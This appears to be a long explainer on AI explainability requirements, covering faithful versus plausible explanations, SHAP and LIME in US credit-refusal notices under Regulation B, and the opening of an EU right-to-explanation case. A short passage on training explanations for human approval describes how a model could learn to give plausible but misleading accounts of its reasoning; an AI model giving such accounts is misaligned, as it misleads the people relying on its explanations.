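# Explainability requirements for AI models, and what training for explainability can deliver

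## What it means to require an explanation of an AI model

An explainability requirement is a rule, or a goal that an organisation sets itself, that requires someone to be told how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output. United States law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. A developer can also set an explainability training goal, which means building and training a model so that it is easier to explain or gives better explanations itself. Both requirements and training goals run into difficulty because people use the word "explanation" for several different things, and because an explanation can satisfy its reader without being true of the model.

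### A model and its parameters

A machine learning model is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as the fields of a loan application or the pixels of a scan, and computes an output, such as a probability of default or a diagnosis. The result depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers that nobody writes by hand. A training algorithm runs through examples with known answers and adjusts the parameters until the error is small. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the task as

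arg min_θ L(f(z; θ), y)

where z is the input, y the right answer, θ the parameters, f(z; θ) the model's output and L a measure of the error. Nothing in the formula concerns whether a person can follow what f does.

For a very small model this hardly matters. Suppose a lender's model has two inputs: the number of late payments in the past two years (L) and the number of years at the present address (A). The model computes 2L − A, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 1. An applicant with two late payments and one year at her address scores 3, so the lender refuses her. Anyone who knows the parameters (2, −1 and the threshold of 1) knows everything about how the model decides.

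That stops being true as models grow. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that anyone can print out all the weights of a deep neural network and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output, but that nobody can understand or use the printout except for trivial problems. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a stricter test, which is that a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Large neural networks fail this test, but so does a linear formula with thousands of inputs, and Lipton thinks an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact network. Sheh and Monteath give the similar example of a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about single inputs. A tree can only approximate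 the boundary "x equals y" with a multitude of separate rules, which are about as informative to a human as a network's weights.

Listing what the model does with every possible input is no way out either. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, consider images of ten by ten black or white pixels. A full table of a model's behaviour on them needs 2^100 rows, roughly 10^30. (The paper puts this above the number of atoms in the observable universe, an overstatement by some fifty orders of magnitude, but nobody could fill in the table anyway.)

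### Who asks, and for what

Requiring an explanation of an AI model may mean requiring a description of the decision procedure it applies in all cases, including which inputs count, in which direction, and what happens at which threshold. It may instead mean requiring the reasons for one outcome, or a description of the model's internal mechanism, meaning the computations that turn inputs into outputs. For large neural networks, describing those computations in terms people understand is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability.

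Official bodies do not share a definition of explainability, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the Bank for International Settlements' series on financial supervision that collected several. US regulatory agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which could refer to a procedure or a mechanism. The OECD wants people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, describes it as how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

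The kind of explanation required depends on who is asking. A person affected by a decision mostly wants the reasons for it, either to do better next time or to contest it. Lipton says that to contest a decision, people need an explanation based on claims that could be shown to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. An operator wants to know when to overrule the system. For example, a judge who knows that a crime was worse than the formal charge needs to know whether the risk score already takes this into account. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that with an opaque model it is very hard to work out how much to add to the score.

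Regulators want to establish whether a firm complies with the law and to hold it to account. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that unlawful discrimination and underpriced insurance risks could go undetected inside a complex model. Developers want to find faults, and may need to understand the model's mechanism to do so. Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) argue in *How should an explanation be?* that explaining a loan model to a rejected applicant requires a fundamentally different explanation from the one given to a data scientist debugging it. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, also lists the objectives of users, developers, auditors, regulators and the people subject to the system separately.

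Many models need no explanation, either because their mistakes matter little or because long use has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give postal code sorting as an example. They argue that people ask for explanations when the formal problem is incomplete, meaning that people care about something they cannot write into the objective or test exhaustively. For example, a bank can measure how often its model predicts defaults correctly, but it cannot write down everything it means by a fair decision, so it asks to see the model's reasoning and judges that instead. If the explanation misstates that reasoning, it can hide the unfairness the bank was looking for.

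### Faithful and plausible explanations

A local explanation concerns one output of a model. For the lending model, an example is "the lender refused you because of your two late payments". A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, such as "late payments count against applicants, and years at one address count in their favour". Local explanations are often feature attributions or counterfactuals. A feature attribution states how much each input contributed to the output (here +4 for the late payments and −1 for the address). A counterfactual states what would have changed the output (with one late payment, the applicant would have scored 1 and the lender would have approved the loan).

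The model is also readable, since its form is simple enough for a person to follow. If the lender used a large neural network instead, it would need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces for a finished model. One such method fits a short rule to the network's past decisions and presents the rule as the reason for them.

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model did to reach its output. For example, "two late payments added 4 to your score" is faithful if the model did add 4 for those payments. A plausible explanation convinces its reader, as "your income is too low for this loan" would convince most people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing the two because an explanation can easily have one property without the other.

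Suppose the lender adds a second program to write refusal letters, and that past applicants who moved often or paid late also tended to earn less. "Income too low" therefore matches most refusals, and the program gives this reason to the applicant with two late payments. She and the loan officer believe the explanation because it is plausible, but it is unfaithful because the model has no income input. If she took a second job, doubled her income and applied again with the same record, her score would still be 3 and the lender would refuse her again.

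Rudin gives a more troubling example of the same failure, involving models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race, which correlates with both in the data Rudin has worked with. A post hoc method could therefore conclude that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black. That rule could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well while describing a computation the model did not perform.

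Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues treat faithfulness as another word for fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation's prediction equals the model's. Fidelity is easy to compute, and it is useful because low fidelity shows that an explanation is wrong somewhere. As Rudin says, an explanation that is right in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. But high fidelity doesn't show that an explanation gives the right reasons. The income rule could match 95% of the lender's decisions and still give the wrong reason in every letter.

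Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to how a model works, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the "reasons" for a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A trial in which explanations improve people's decisions is therefore evidence that the explanations are useful, but not that they are faithful.

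Better tests check the explanation against the model's behavior. If an explanation identifies certain words as decisive, a researcher can delete them and see whether the output changes, then delete the supposedly irrelevant words and see whether it stays the same. Such tests are mostly useful for catching bad explanations, since passing them rarely proves that an explanation is good. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method that simplifies a complex model to fail on some inputs, and they prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and particular inputs, rather than simply whether it is faithful.

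### Training for explainability

Developers can train for explainability by restricting the model's form. Rudin describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form", for instance so that it uses few inputs, or so that the predicted risk never falls when the number of late payments rises. Barbiero and De Felice's group distinguish two ways to impose such a constraint. The developer can add a penalty to the training error, which works with any model but only encourages the desired property, or build the constraint into the architecture, where it holds for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. Claims that an architecture is interpretable still need testing. Jacovi and Goldberg recall that researchers considered attention, a component of language models that weights some words more than others, inherently interpretable until later experiments cast doubt on whether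 the weights reflected how the model reached its outputs.

Another way is to reward explanations that people, or other models acting as judges, approve of. Lipton describes an early version in which one model chose actions in a game and another, trained to imitate what human players had said, explained the strategy in words. Approval is a reasonable target for clarity but a poor one for truth, because nothing in this procedure compares the explanation with the computation it is meant to explain. A judge who reads the two letters to the loan applicant may well prefer the one about income, and training would then produce more letters like it. Lipton warned in 2016 that optimising explanations to please people could yield ones that are misleading but plausible, and compared this with admissions officers who cite "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason is race or gender. *Aligning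 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

If a model produces language, a developer can also train it to report checkable facts about itself. The developer might ask the model whether its answer would have been different without a certain sentence in the prompt, then delete the sentence, run the model again and reward the report if it was right. Because the report is checked against the model's behaviour, a convincing falsehood earns no reward. However, developers can only grade reports on questions they can settle by other means. A model that does well on those questions could still be wrong about the rest, which are the ones for which people most need a report.

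### The missing definition

Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, yet researchers kept claiming that their models were interpretable. He sorted the existing ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He asked that anyone making a claim about interpretability define it first. A year later Doshi-Velez and Kim counted more than 20,000 publications on the subject in five years and found little consensus on what interpretability was or how to test it. They wrote that much of the testing came down to "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and their main contribution was a scheme of three kinds of test. The most demanding has experts perform the real task.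 A less demanding kind gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The least demanding uses no people and measures a proxy, such as the number of rules, which is useful only if earlier experiments have shown that it tracks human understanding.

Researchers still disagree about terminology. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), which combines interviews with a literature review, found that some researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others distinguish between them in different ways.

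Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier work, including that of Lipton and of Doshi-Velez and Kim, offers no formal way to verify interpretability. Their starting point is close to that of *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), where a function is interpretable if it and its user reach the same results from the same inputs. They treat this condition as necessary but not sufficient. They also require that the model keep only the information the task needs, that its variables have the same meaning in the model as they do for the user, and that it belong to a class of models the user can reason about. For example, a student who can only add up weighted inputs will never reproduce a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two switches is on. A researcher who can work with nonlinear functions will, so the model is interpretable for the researcher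 but not for the student.

This is more precise than the position in 2016, because somebody could demonstrate that a model fails any one of the conditions. It is also strict enough to exclude conventional feature attribution, which Barbiero and colleagues say leaves the user with too many inputs to check. Yet the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in guidance that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise, suggests that firms could deploy complex models if they add feature attribution tools such as Shapley values or LIME, while recognising their limitations. A firm could follow that guidance and still have a model that is not interpretable under the new definition.

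The definition also assumes that someone has already written down which concepts the user has and what kinds of models she can reason about. That may be feasible for a data scientist, but for everyone who might apply for a loan, it is most of the difficulty and would take the experiments with people that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for.

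## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In 1976 Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, to give refused applicants a right to specific reasons. Lenders have to explain the individual refusal but not their whole model, so lawyers have applied the right for fifty years without having to agree on what interpretability is. But they do need a way to decide which of a scoring system's many factors were the reasons for a refusal, and machine learning has made that much harder.

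### What a lender must tell the applicant

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer finance, is responsible for Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. Once a lender has a complete application, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an existing account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), a letter is insufficient if it says only that the applicant missed a qualifying score or failed to meet the lender's internal standards.

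The official commentary on paragraph 9(b)(2) of the regulation, part of the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, contains most of the detail. The CFPB does not fix the number of reasons, but thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", so explanations must be faithful. A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scores, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It must name the real factor even if the applicant cannot see how that factor, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, relates to repaying a loan.

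Regulation B does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". The applicant therefore learns which factor mattered, but not how much it mattered. The regulation also does not require a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the applicant what value would have been good enough.

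The 2022 circular gives two main purposes for the duty, drawn from court decisions and a Senate report. Lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain their decisions, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information. Both purposes depend on the reasons being true. On the first, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that if unfaithful reasons were acceptable, a lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and give an innocuous reason instead.

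The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied the rule to lenders who use unusual data. Suppose an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession. The lender might believe that her profession affects her future income, but giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not satisfy the duty, because the algorithm scored the profession. The CFPB also thought "purchasing history" too vague for a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops. Lenders also may not tick the nearest item on the regulator's sample form if the real reason isn't on it.

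### Choosing reasons from a table of points

Some refusals are easy to explain. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy on record, it must give that as the reason. Refusals based on a scoring system are harder to explain, because the system adds up points for several factors and an applicant who falls short has usually lost points on most of them.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose which reasons to give. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average and gives as reasons the factors on which she falls furthest below it. The average can cover either applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

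Suppose a lender's pass mark is 170 and an applicant scores 135.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Account age | 20 | 32 | 12 | 45 | 25 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 27 | 2 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 135 | 174 | 39 | 220 | 85 |

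Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant's main problem is her card balances, followed by account age and then payment history. Compared with all applicants, payment history comes first and card balances third. The order differs because people who barely passed tend to have poor payment histories too, so hers stands out less. If the lender gives only two reasons, Regulation B permits it to list either card balances and account age, from the first comparison, or payment history and account age, from the second.

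Neither ranking is a reliable guide to what she should do next. She needs 35 more points to pass. If she matched the average card balances of those who just passed, she would have 150 points and the lender would refuse her again. If she matched the average payment history of all applicants, she would have exactly 170 and pass, even though payment history is only the third reason in the letter based on those who just passed.

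One advantage of the method is that anyone with the table of points and the averages, such as an examiner, can redo the subtraction and check whether the letter lists the right factors. The applicant has neither, so she depends on the lender and the examiner.

### Shapley values and SHAP

A neural network has no table of points, and nor does a set of boosted trees (many small decision trees whose outputs the model adds together). A lender that uses one needs another way to divide a score among the inputs. A common choice comes from the theory of cooperative games. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley considered how a group of players should share what they earn together. His solution was to imagine the players joining one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises when that player joins, and average these amounts over every possible order of joining. With n players, the share of player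 j is

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is what a group S earns by itself, |S| is the number of players in it, and the sum runs over every group that does not include j. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before j. The second is what j adds on joining them.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, treats the model's inputs as the players. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sets out a version for lending. It starts with a reference person who passed, and replaces that person's values with the applicant's, one factor at a time. The earnings of a group of factors S are

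v(S) = f(x_S, r_−S) − f(r)

where f is the model, x the applicant and r the reference person. In words, v(S) is the change in the score when the factors in S take the applicant's values and the rest keep the reference person's. The factor's share is its average contribution over all orders of replacement, and the lender then averages the shares over everyone in the comparison group. The shares always add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the group's average score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, call this property completeness.

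The order of replacement makes no difference when the score is a sum of points, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n), where f_j(x_j) is the number of points for factor j. Replacing factor j changes the total by f_j(x_j) − f_j(r_j), whichever factors the lender has already replaced. Averaged over the comparison group, the share of factor j is the applicant's points for that factor minus the group's average. For the applicant above, SHAP therefore gives the same shortfalls as the table. With the people who just passed as the comparison group, they are −10 for payment history, −15 for card balances, −12 for account age and −2 for recent applications. With all applicants as the comparison group, they are −35, −20, −25 and −5.

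So for an additive score, SHAP reproduces the commentary's method, including its dependence on the comparison group, and the lender's choice of group determines which reasons come first. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* warns that an exact sum confirms that the shares account for the comparison, but not that the lender chose an appropriate one. The shares in both rows of numbers add up exactly, but the two rows put different reasons first.

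The result depends on SHAP varying the factors independently. Factors not yet set to the applicant's values take their values from the comparison group, regardless of what the applicant is like. A conditional version takes those values from people who resemble the applicant on the factors already set. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work in which this version gave large shares to inputs that were irrelevant to the model. A lender that relied on it could name a factor that its system never scored, which the commentary forbids.

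### When factors count only in combination

Many lenders adopt machine learning because it can find combinations of factors that a sum of points would miss. Suppose a model deducts 40 points when an applicant's card balances exceed 80% of her limit and she has also applied for other credit in the past three months, but deducts nothing for either condition alone. The applicant meets both conditions and the reference person meets neither. If SHAP first replaces the reference person's balances with the applicant's, the score stays the same, and the recent application then lowers it by 40 points. In the opposite order, the balances lower the score by 40 points. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes 20 points to each factor.

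This divides the loss fairly, but either change alone would give her back all 40 points. Suppose she also lost 25 points for a short account history. SHAP would rank account age first, with 25 points, followed by the other two factors with 20 each. But she would gain more from paying down her cards than from having an older account.

SHAP's answer depends on the comparison group too. If the reference person also had high balances, replacing the balances would change nothing in either order, and SHAP would assign all 40 points to the recent application. The commentary's method cannot determine which answer is right, because it compares points factor by factor and no single factor accounts for these 40 points. It is hard to see how a lender could show that its results were "substantially similar" to those of a calculation that nobody can perform on its model.

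Lenders also have to reduce a long list of inputs to a few reasons, and combinations of inputs complicate this step too. Suppose the model takes off 30 points only if an applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a recent application. Shapley's formula gives each of the three 10 points. If the lender adds up the two card inputs, they get 20 points and the recent application gets 10. But if the lender treats the two card inputs as a single input from the start, the cards and the recent application get 15 points each. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that lenders therefore cannot in general obtain a group's share by adding up the output of TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from trees. Even with a correct share for the group, the lender can't tell from it whether to cite high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

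### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, generates many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. They describe how the score responds to small changes in the applicant's data, whereas SHAP describes how the applicant differs from a comparison group.

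SHAP and LIME explanations can therefore disagree without either containing an error. If an applicant's payment history earns exactly the average number of points, SHAP gives it a share of zero, but LIME will still give it a large coefficient if a slightly better record would raise her score. In the example with the 40 points, suppose the applicant's balances are at 95% of her limit. Most of the altered copies will stay above 80%, so LIME will give balances a coefficient near zero, while SHAP assigns them 20 points.

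### Whether the methods agree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work in American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy contribute to a loan refusal in one explanation and count in the applicant's favour in another.

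They turned these complaints into measures. Feature agreement is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share, and rank agreement is the fraction that they share and put in the same position. For the applicant in the table, the two comparison groups produce a lot of disagreement, even though the model and formula are the same. Feature agreement is 0.5 for the top two reasons, and rank agreement is 0.5 over all four, since only account age and recent applications keep their places.

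The experiments compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four that use gradients, the rates at which a model's output changes with each input. The data included 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each, 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each, news articles, and photographs. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, and it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple model that works much like adding up points.

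Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

How far this applies to lending is uncertain. Several of the methods calculate different things, so some disagreement is expected. The measures also pick the top features by the size of their effect, whether they helped or hurt the person, while a refusal letter needs only the ones that hurt. Still, a lender that runs two methods and gets two different lists has to send one of them, and Regulation B has no rule for choosing between them.

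*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a training goal that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This would keep a lender from having two different lists of reasons for the same refusal. Whether it would make the list more accurate depends on how the training changes the model. Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they study recover how a linear model responds to changes in its inputs, so training that pushed a model towards a linear form would improve both agreement and accuracy. Otherwise, two methods could agree on the wrong reasons.

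### Tests on lending models

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the most relevant test, conducted with the non-profit research group FinRegLab. JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth were among the funders. Seven technology companies that supply explanation tools took part, six of them in the section on refusal notices, and the researchers also ran open-source tools. Using credit bureau records from a representative sample of American consumers between 2009 and 2017, they trained four models, ranging from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

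They then sampled 3,000 credit card applicants whose chance of default was above 10% according to a boosted-tree model, and treated them as if they had been refused credit. The companies had to name four drivers of each refusal, the number that a notice typically gives.

Nobody knew the true reasons for a refusal, so Blattner and Spiess tested the answers indirectly. In one test, they looked for other applicants who resembled the refused person on the four drivers. If those drivers mattered, the model should have refused most of these applicants too. In another test, they improved the four drivers and measured whether the predicted risk of default fell more than when they improved four random features, or four features closely correlated with the drivers.

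Some tools did well on both tests, for both simple and complex models, but others did no better than random or correlated features. The successful tools all used SHAP and chose the inputs that raised the predicted risk the most. The rest either used LIME or chose the inputs with the largest SHAP values in either direction, and they did well on simple models but struggled with complex ones. Choosing inputs in either direction can select ones that helped the applicant. For example, if a long account history greatly lowers her predicted risk, it has a large SHAP value, but it is not a reason for refusing her.

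The successful tools also tended to agree, which is more encouraging than the results of Krishna and colleagues. When they disagreed on complex models, it was mostly because they picked different near-duplicate inputs, such as mortgage payments 30 days late and mortgage payments 60 days late. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers grouped such inputs.

The companies did less well when the researchers asked how a refused applicant could get approved within a year. For complex models, changing a few inputs often did not reverse the refusal unless the changes were impractically large. In a model with hundreds of inputs, each one has only a small effect, so even an accurate list of the top four can leave out most of what led to the refusal.

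These results support only the claim that a well-chosen SHAP tool can find inputs that matter to a refusal. Blattner and Spiess say they cannot confirm that the tools found the most important ones. They also could not test how a lender then translates inputs into the broad reasons given in the letter, because the data provider had masked the descriptions of certain features. Applicants see only those reasons, which may compress hundreds or thousands of inputs into four phrases.

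### Limits that better tools cannot remove

Some failures follow from the mathematics rather than from poor tools. In a 2024 *PNAS* paper, Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own contribution.

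Suppose someone sees only the attribution and wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the model's output. Let sensitivity be the probability that she recognises a model whose output rises, and specificity the probability that she recognises one whose output falls, each in the worst case. For any reasonably flexible class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks, the theorem states that

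specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. So no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof works because an applicant's SHAP value depends on how the model scores the comparison group, which includes many people unlike her. Suppose a score has one input, the percentage of her card limit that she uses. She uses 50% and gets 30 points, and near that level each extra percentage point lowers her score by one point. If the comparison group also averages 30 points, her SHAP value is zero. Now take a second model that also gives her 30 points but raises her score by one point for each extra percentage point near 50%. A developer can make the group average 30 again by changing the scores of people far from 50%. Her SHAP value is zero under both models, although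 she would raise her score by using less of her limit under the first and more under the second.

Real models might not have the problem that the models in the proof have, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They tested whether the methods could identify which direction raised the output and which features the model was sensitive to. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, such as the credit records, but in many other cases they did no better than guessing.

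This result and Blattner and Spiess's finding that some SHAP tools picked features well can both be right, because the tests differed. Blattner and Spiess took the few features that contributed most to each refusal and improved them together, while Bilodeau and colleagues tested individual features under small changes and used different data and models.

The theorem is also less damaging to refusal notices than it sounds, at least under the letter of the law. The commentary's method compares an applicant with other people, which SHAP can do, and does not require a lender to predict the effect of a small change. But the theorem does undermine the aim of educating applicants. Someone who reads "card balances" in a refusal letter will naturally conclude that lower balances would help her, and the attribution behind the letter cannot guarantee that they would.

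A lender can find out what changing a feature would do by making the change and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to a group of ten features, under certain assumptions about how quickly its output can change. The test would detect more than 90% of sensitive models, with no false alarms. But the worst-case number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing every combination of hundreds of features is impractical.

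Correlated inputs cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and a computer program has checked each step of the proof. Suppose that late mortgage payments and late card payments nearly always occur together. Two equally accurate models could then rely on different inputs, one mostly on the mortgage payments and the other mostly on the card payments. A faithful ranking must put different inputs first for the two models, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking must place one input above the other.

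*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a case study that compares SHAP rankings across several models of credit card default, treats consistency as vital for refusal notices. The commentary on choosing reasons requires an accurate description of the factors that counted in the system that refused the applicant, but it does not require consistency. If a lender retrains its model, someone who applies twice with the same record may get two different explanations. Both may be correct, though that is unlikely to reassure the applicant. If a lender has to give up one of the three properties, the law seems to favor giving up stability.

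All of this assumes that the lender wants to find the real reasons. A lender that wanted to hide them could build its model so that methods such as LIME and SHAP produced harmless-looking explanations.

### The rules in 2026

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders could not use an algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. It added in a footnote that lenders had to be able to validate the accuracy of post hoc explanations, because these only approximate a model, and that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. As Blattner and Spiess point out, the CFPB did not say how to do the validation. A lender can avoid the approximation by using a readable model.

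On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew this circular and the one from 2023, which were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gave general reasons for the withdrawals and did not single out the circulars on refusal notices for criticism. It said that it wanted to issue guidance only where that was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

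The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it survived the withdrawal of the CFPB's guidance. The 2023 circular had described itself as a policy statement that imposed no legal requirements. Lenders must still describe accurately the factors they scored, and neither the regulation nor its commentary makes an exception for complicated models. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can also enforce consumer finance law. But lenders and applicants no longer have the regulator's explicit position that complexity is no excuse and that someone must check the approximations. A lender could now argue that running a standard SHAP tool is enough, and the CFPB has said it will not prioritize enforcing the withdrawn guidance.

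The CFPB finalized amendments to Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but kept the requirement to give reasons and the commentary's methods for choosing them. According to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments narrow the rule against discouraging applicants, restrict special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders, and remove the provisions on disparate impact, meaning liability for neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the CFPB received opposed the rule.

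The change may still affect what an applicant can do with the reasons. Suppose a letter truthfully gives "length of residence" as a reason, and this factor excludes far more applicants from one ethnic group than from others. The applicant can no longer use Regulation B to argue that this effect is unlawful in itself. KPMG (2026) notes that other laws on disparate impact, including state laws, remain unchanged.

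Banks have a separate reason to understand their models, because supervisors expect them to manage the risk that a model is wrong. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, worked with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to replace its 2011 guidance on managing this risk. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers the testing, validation and monitoring of statistical models, which would include a boosted-tree credit score. But the agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

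The OCC also rescinded its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. Blattner and Spiess had cited that bulletin for the practice of ensuring that every relationship in a lending model has an intuitive, defensible connection with the risk of default. This practice makes it less likely that a lender writing a refusal notice will have to name a factor that neither it nor the applicant understands.

The new guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies call these systems novel and rapidly evolving, and plan to ask for information about how banks use them. If a bank used a language model to decide on loan applications, Regulation B would still require it to give refused applicants an accurate statement of the reasons, but the guidance on testing and validation would not apply to the model.

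## The Vienna phone contract and the European right to an explanation

In the European Union, people who want an explanation of an automated decision mostly rely on data protection law, which covers phone companies and employers as well as lenders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives everyone the right to access the personal data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to automated decision-making can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, ruled on the question on 27 February 2025 in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract.

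### A good score and a refusal

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman the judges call CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) rated her not creditworthy enough for the monthly payment. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

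D&B had told CK very little. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B gave her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the information she received showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal of a phone contract costing €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that D&B had infringed the GDPR, but it did not specify what the company had to disclose. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, although the company had provided nothing new since. CK then took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. That court had to work out exactly what to order, and appointed an expert to help. The expert thought D&B should disclose at least:

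- the personal data it had processed to form each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced her score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value (for instance, whether everyone in their thirties gets the same number of points).

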